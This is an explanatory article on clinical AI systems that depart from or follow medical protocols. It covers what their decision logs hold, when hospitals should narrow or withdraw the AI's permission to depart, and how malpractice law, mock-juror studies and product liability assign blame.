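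Pointing to a fact about the patient may work better than giving only a recommendation. In the think-aloud study, one display highlighted a patient's history of heart valve disease. Four of the five doctors who saw it looked for further evidence and decided that the problem had resolved and that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors who saw no AI display gave her more than a litre. The numbers are tiny, and nobody knows which choice was better for her. For an unusual insulin dose, the screen could show the two glucose readings and the question "Is the patient still being fed?"

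Clinicians also need to override the system when they have relevant information that it lacks. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis*, electronic records miss some changes in a patient's fluid balance, so a system may recommend more fluid when the doctor can see that the patient already has too much. Overriding the system is sound in that case, and the doctor should record the reason.

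### What a useful record holds

Decision2Care, the diagnostic system that Bao's team built, produces probabilities instead of text, so it avoids unreliable written explanations. At each step it gives a probability to every option on a list, and fixed rules turn the probabilities into actions. For instance, it orders a test if the probability that the test is needed reaches 0.5. The log records each question, the patient's data at that moment, the probabilities and the rule.

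A reviewer can then follow how the assessment changed. In one patient with abdominal pain, the probability of a blood clot in the lungs was 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan. The reviewer can also rerun the case without a particular result. When the researchers left out two blood tests for pancreatitis, accuracy in patients with that disease fell by 54 percentage points, while leaving out the imaging reports made no difference. They traced each of four confident mistakes to a single imaging report.

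This method shows which facts changed the answer, but not whether the system was right to give them so much weight. Bao and colleagues also used old records and call for trials in live care.

For a departure, the record should include:

- the patient's data as the system had them, with the time of each reading
- what the protocol prescribed, and the versions of the protocol, the permission and the software
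- the options the system considered and the limits it checked
- whom it called, when, and how long they took to answer
- the human's decision and reason, and what the patient actually received
- what happened to the patient afterwards.

Decision2Care answered an average of 233 questions per case, and a clinician taking over at night can't read a record that long. Under York's guidance, the log should help clinicians understand the situation quickly, so the hospital needs a short handover note as well as the full record.

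The record should not reward compliance for its own sake. *Investigating Why Clinicians Deviate from Standards of Care* found a protocol for taking patients off ventilators coded so rigidly into the electronic record that staff had to make an extra effort to get credit for following it. A record that offers only "complied" and "did not comply" would have the same weakness as an adherence score. Auditors should also sample cases where the system followed the protocol, since some of those patients may have needed a departure.

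### Narrowing or withdrawing the permission

The hospital should decide in advance which findings will change the permission, and who can suspend it at night or at a weekend.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A serious harm that the departure may have caused | Suspend the permission at once and review the case |
| More overrides than usual | Read the reasons, and exclude the affected group of patients if they share a cause |
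| A software update | Return the system to advice only until it has passed tests on recorded cases |
| A new guideline or safety warning | Withdraw the permission if the new guidance contradicts it; revise the protocol if the guidance supports it |
| Calls that go unanswered | Limit the permission to hours when a prescriber is available |

A rise in the override rate can be due to chance. Suppose clinicians normally override 6 per cent of departures, and one month they override 12 out of 100. If nothing had changed and the cases were independent, 12 or more overrides would occur in about 1 month in 60. A hospital that checks every month would have about an 18 per cent chance of at least one such false alarm in a year. The increase is a good reason to read the twelve records, but not strong enough evidence to end the permission automatically. If eight of the twelve patients had just stopped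 tube feeding, the hospital should exclude such patients from the permission straight away.

A falling override rate can also be a warning. The system may have improved, or staff may have stopped checking it, which RegDesk's summary of the FDA guidance calls complacency. A hospital can find out which by adding deliberately wrong proposals to its simulation training and counting how many of them staff catch. It should not add wrong proposals to the care of real patients.

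Updates are easier to test if the hospital has kept full records. Jia and colleagues say that any update to the AI should prompt a review of the criteria for delegating cases to it. The hospital could run the new version on last year's cases and examine every case where its answer differs from the old version's. This need not be expensive, since one run of Decision2Care on all 546 admissions cost $1.31 at list prices. But the test shows only that the system's behaviour has changed, so clinicians still have to judge whether each change is an improvement. Some effects will appear only in patients treated after the update.

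## Who is liable when an AI system departs from a protocol, or keeps to it wrongly

If a patient suffers harm after an AI system departs from a protocol, or follows one that does not suit the patient, a court may have to decide who pays compensation, even if the hospital authorised what the system did. In a malpractice claim, the patient must normally prove that a health professional owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and thereby caused the injury. That standard is what a reasonably competent professional in the same field would have done, so a decision can turn out badly without being negligent.

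### The weight of a guideline in court

English courts treat guidelines as evidence of reasonable practice. A doctor who follows NICE guidance usually has a strong defence unless the guidance itself was flawed (Berz, 2026, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*). Doctors who depart from an established protocol need to give a reason, because a court may infer negligence from an unexplained departure. If they did not record the reason at the time, they may struggle to supply one years later.

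*From Guidelines to Algorithms* (Caterini, Guzzo and Rocca, 2026) reports that other European courts also leave room for judgement. German guidelines are not binding and cannot replace an expert's opinion, though they can count as evidence. A 2017 Italian law protects doctors from criminal punishment for some errors of skill if they followed guidelines that suited the case. Italy's Supreme Court has held that doctors should adapt guidelines to the patient and depart from them when necessary, so following one is not a complete defence.

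### Bolam, Bolitho and the two schools of thought

In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy. His doctors had not given him a muscle relaxant or restrained him, and doctors at the time differed on both points. The court found no negligence because a doctor meets the standard of care by following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. That body can be small, as in *De Freitas v O'Brien* (1995), where the Court of Appeal accepted the practice of about 11 spinal surgeons when the country had more than 1,000 orthopaedic surgeons and neurosurgeons.

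*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added that the supporting opinion must have a logical basis. Experts who defend a practice must have weighed its risks and benefits. A judge may reject an opinion that lacks this basis, but judges rarely do. In *Bolitho*, which concerned a child who died after doctors did not intubate him, the House of Lords accepted the defence experts' view.

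Several US states have a similar rule, the "two schools of thought" doctrine. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court set out a demanding version in *Jones v. Chidester* (1992). When competent medical authorities disagree, a doctor is not liable for choosing a treatment that a "considerable number" of recognised and respected professionals in the field support. The court did not set a number, but it required the doctor to prove that the second school of thought exists.

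These tests suit software poorly because they compare a doctor's decision with what other doctors do, and a policy learned from patient records may match no doctor's practice. Some specialists would support starting vasopressin early, for example, but no group of doctors follows the hour-by-hour advice of the rule that Kalimouttou's team derived. *Bolitho* also requires reasons that a judge can examine, which an AI system may not provide. A doctor who accepts the system's advice can give their own reasons, but the defence then rests on those reasons and the AI adds little to it.

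Software owes no duty of care and cannot be negligent, so a court has to look for a person or organisation that chose it, configured it or approved its advice.

A Delphi panel's ratings could help a hospital prove that respectable experts support a departure, especially if the panellists were independent and gave reasons. But the panel approved the departure for a particular type of patient. If the system misread a glucose sensor and applied the departure to a patient of another type, the panel's support would be no defence.

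### Eight combinations of advice and response

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) is the best-known analysis of how US malpractice law would treat a doctor who uses AI. It rests on the rule, as summarised by the trade outlet Radiology Business, that doctors are liable only if they fail to follow the standard of care and an injury results.

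Suppose an AI system recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a much higher one. In the table, only one of the two doses suits the patient, and the other causes harm.

| AI recommends | Advice is | Doctor | Patient | Doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Right | Follows it | Does well | No |
| Standard care | Right | Rejects it | Harmed | Yes |
| Standard care | Wrong | Follows it | Harmed | No |
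| Standard care | Wrong | Rejects it | Does well | No |
| Non-standard care | Right | Follows it | Does well | No |
| Non-standard care | Right | Rejects it | Harmed | No |
| Non-standard care | Wrong | Follows it | Harmed | Yes |
| Non-standard care | Wrong | Rejects it | Does well | No |

Four combinations of AI advice and doctor's decision harm the patient, but the doctor is liable only in the two that involve non-standard care. In the other two, the doctor kept to standard care when it was wrong for the patient, in one case after the AI had recommended the better treatment. The safest way for doctors to avoid liability is therefore to use AI only to confirm standard practice, which wastes much of its potential.

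Price and colleagues expected this to change gradually. According to HealthExec, they predicted that doctors would be able to cite AI advice as a defence for departing from standard care well before courts held anyone liable for rejecting it. MedTech Dive reported that they also thought AI could eventually become part of the standard of care.

US law has moved somewhat in that direction. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many US courts, approved a restatement of malpractice law that relies less on customary practice. Under it, a doctor could more easily argue that a departure was reasonable even if few colleagues would have made it. Price has since turned to regulation. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes his argument that oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians to review every AI recommendation.

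### How mock jurors judge the doctor

Lay jurors decide many US malpractice trials, and their judgements may not follow the 2019 analysis. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this in an online experiment in March 2020, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend doses. The system advised either the standard dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or a non-standard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient.

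Each participant read one of the four versions and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability. Of the 2,060 people who finished, the researchers excluded 704, mostly for failing questions that checked whether they had understood the case. The researchers report similar results when they include everyone.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians stood in for the court-appointed medical experts on whose opinions German courts usually rely.

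| Advice and response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Non-standard, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper gives the physicians' second rating as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

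Under the 2019 rule, a doctor who harms a patient by following non-standard AI advice is liable, but one who rejects that advice and gives standard care is not. American participants in 2020 rated the doctor who accepted the advice as slightly more reasonable than the one who rejected it. In the newer samples, the two ratings were statistically equivalent. Doctors therefore seem to gain little protection by rejecting non-standard AI advice and giving standard care.

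The doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give standard treatment got the lowest rating in every group. Among Americans, the rating gap between doctors who accepted this advice and those who rejected it fell from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023.

Both teams conclude that people consider whether the treatment was standard and whether the doctor followed the AI. The evidence is weaker among the German physicians. They rated accepting the AI's advice higher than rejecting it overall, but the effect of accepting it did not differ significantly between standard and non-standard care. A simpler explanation, that they favoured the doctor who followed the AI, fits their answers almost as well.

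Every patient in the study came to harm, so when the doctor rejected the AI's advice, participants could infer that the advice had been right. They may have blamed the doctor for ignoring a correct warning rather than simply for rejecting an AI's advice. Participants heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate with other jurors. All of them judged the same cancer case, and none had to award damages.

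Studies of radiology suggest that jurors respond to details a hospital can control. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which mock jurors considered a missed brain bleed. When the AI had missed it too, half the jurors sided with the patient, but only a third did so if they learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. When the AI had found something the radiologist missed, this hurt the radiologist's defence.

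*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, a follow-up with 282 participants, suggests that radiologists may face less blame if they read a scan once without the AI and again with it. According to AJMC (2026), nobody yet knows whether a double reading helps when the AI misses the abnormality.

### Whether a doctor must defer to a more accurate machine

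Some legal scholars expect malpractice law to require doctors in certain fields to use AI once it is demonstrably better than they are. Berz argues that accuracy alone cannot create such a duty in England. A system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor or do well for a particular kind of patient. It may also improve results overall while misdiagnosing more patients from groups that its training data underrepresent.

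Even an accurate system can be wrong about most of the patients it flags. Suppose 1 per cent of the people screened have cancer, and the system detects 90 per cent of cancers but also flags 9 per cent of people without cancer. Among 1,000 people, it would flag 9 of the 10 with cancer and about 89 of the 990 without it. Only about 9 per cent of those flagged would have cancer, so it is reasonable for a doctor to order another test before operating.

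Berz would expect doctors to use a system only if a regulator has approved it, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, and its makers have disclosed what it is for, what data they used and where it performs poorly. A doctor who didn't use such a system would have to explain why. Good reasons would include a patient's refusal or a case outside the system's intended scope, but not general unease about AI.

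For a doctor to have a duty to follow a particular recommendation, they would also need to be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the system made it. The screen might show the size and growth of a lesion, the uncertainty in the estimate, and a warning if the patient differs from those in the training data. Without such an explanation, Berz argues, the doctor would be legally responsible for a decision they could not assess.

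This last condition is open to challenge. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that they help patients. If a large trial showed that following an unexplained AI recommendation saved lives, it would be hard to defend ignoring it just because the software gave no reason. The experiments on clinicians' use of AI also found that explanations can increase trust in wrong answers. Good trial evidence in similar patients seems a better basis for a duty than a plausible explanation. Berz's condition is easier to defend for today's systems, since few have evidence of that quality. Her argument covers diagnostic machine learning but not generative AI.

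In her view, following an endorsed system would usually be reasonable, but a doctor could still be negligent for accepting a result that contradicts the patient's symptoms. For example, if a system finds no brain tumour in a patient whose neurological signs keep getting worse, the doctor should investigate further.

### Missing records

An opaque system could make it harder for an injured patient to prove negligence, but missing records can count against the defence. Berz cites *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), in which the court judged an employee's evidence more favourably because the employer had failed to make required noise measurements. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the court refused to draw a similar inference from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it.

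A hospital that deletes an AI system's output may be in a worse position if the law required it to keep the logs. The EU AI Act will require organisations to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, once those duties apply to medical devices. Claims often arrive later, so hospitals should keep the logs for longer. The log should also show why the clinician accepted or overrode the advice, since an English court may ask for the reason.

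### Treating the doctor and the AI as one unit

Doctors can face blame for following bad advice and for ignoring good advice. Medical Economics reports that Shefali Patil of the University of Texas at Austin and her co-authors call this a "no-win" situation, because doctors answer for tools they may not fully understand.

*Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care* (Aiersilan, 2026) argues that the design of clinical AI already shapes the standard of care, because it influences which diagnoses doctors consider. It proposes treating the doctor and the AI as a single unit responsible for the diagnosis. The doctor would see the patient's original data as well as the AI's assessment, and would have to justify agreeing or disagreeing with it. Hospitals would formally protect clinicians who override faulty advice after examining it critically.

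The required comparison is a reasonable safeguard, though staff may not have time for it in an emergency. The proposal is less convincing as a rule of liability, because a patient cannot collect damages from a doctor and a program as a pair. A court would still have to divide the damages between the doctor, the hospital and the program's maker. Aiersilan acknowledges that AI makes these parties' responsibilities harder to separate, but does not say how a court should divide the damages.

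### When no clinician approves the act

*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts hold the clinician responsible for the final decision when an AI system only advises. If the system acts without a clinician's approval, the patient will probably have to claim against the hospital or the system's maker.

A hospital can be vicariously liable for its employees, meaning it pays for their negligence at work. It can also be liable for its own negligence in choosing, setting up or monitoring a system. Because software is not an employee, a claim of vicarious liability may fail if no member of staff did anything wrong. Berz mentions the legal scholar Phillip Morgan's proposal to create vicarious liability for AI by statute.

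A claim against the maker would usually rely on product liability. The patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but often not that anyone was careless. US courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In the European Union, Directive 2024/2853 explicitly includes software, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Caterini and colleagues explain that the directive also makes it easier to obtain technical information from the maker, and in some circumstances lets courts presume that a defect caused the harm, which the maker can try to disprove. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it.

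The insulin system described earlier could lead to quite different claims:

- **The pump gives a dose that is not in the protocol.** This is a malfunction, so the patient would probably claim against the maker, or against the hospital if it had skipped maintenance.
- **The system follows the protocol for a patient whose tube feed has stopped.** The software worked as designed, so the better claim may be against the hospital for a protocol that ignored feeding. The maker could share the blame if its instructions did not warn that the system needs this information.
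- **The system departs within the hospital's permission.** The hospital accepted this risk in writing, and both sides could use its records. If a nurse on the Delphi panel had warned about false low readings, the patient could argue that the hospital foresaw the error. The hospital would need to show how it had responded to her warning.

No court has decided cases like these, and contracts between hospitals and makers may divide the costs differently.

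It is also uncertain whom the maker of an AI system must warn. Under a US rule called the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug company can usually meet its duty to warn by informing the prescriber instead of the patient. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, argue that the maker of an autonomous system has a weaker case for warning only professionals if the system advises patients directly and no prescriber reads the warning. They suggest that ordinary malpractice law may require clinicians to ask patients whether they have taken prescribing advice from a chatbot. They cite a study in which ChatGPT wrongly reported no interaction between the COVID-19 drug Paxlovid and verapamil, a heart drug.

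Utah's prescribing pilots could produce the first real tests of who is liable. Doctronic's prescriptions may eventually carry the name of a doctor who has not reviewed the case, and the state's policy office has objected to the company's attempts to disclaim liability. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, said in June 2026 that it was unclear whether the company would be responsible in the way a signing doctor is. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), she said that courts had not settled the question, mainly because no one had yet brought it to them. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, which may give patients a source of compensation but does not establish who is legally at fault.

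### Whether the law favours the protocol

A doctor's risk of losing a claim depends both on how often patients are harmed and on how likely a harmed patient is to win:

successful claims = harmed patients × chance that each one wins

Suppose a protocol harms 4 patients per 1,000 and a departure from it harms 2. If harmed patients win a claim 10 per cent of the time after standard care and 30 per cent after a departure, the protocol leads to 0.4 successful claims per 1,000 patients and the departure to 0.6. The departure would lead to fewer successful claims only if harmed patients' chance of winning after it was below 20 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how a doctor could have a legal reason to choose the worse treatment.

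Dai and Singh (2021) include the same incentive in their model of doctors' use of AI, in which standard treatment is essentially immune from liability. The juror experiments suggest that the incentive is weaker when AI recommends the departure, because participants rated accepting and rejecting non-standard advice as about equally reasonable. If harmed patients were equally likely to win in both cases, a departure that was safer than standard treatment would also lead to fewer claims. However, ratings of reasonableness are not verdicts, and doctors may act on what they believe the law is.

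Doctors probably feel the most pressure to follow a protocol when the AI recommends it too. A doctor who departs from it would have to explain why both the protocol and the AI were wrong for this patient. If the AI has merely learned an outdated protocol, its agreement adds no medical evidence but makes the departure harder to defend. Hospitals can reduce this pressure by approving justified exceptions in advance and recording the reasons for overrides. In England, NHS trusts normally pay for their employees' negligence, so hospital doctors have less to fear financially. They may still worry about a complaint or a regulator's investigation.
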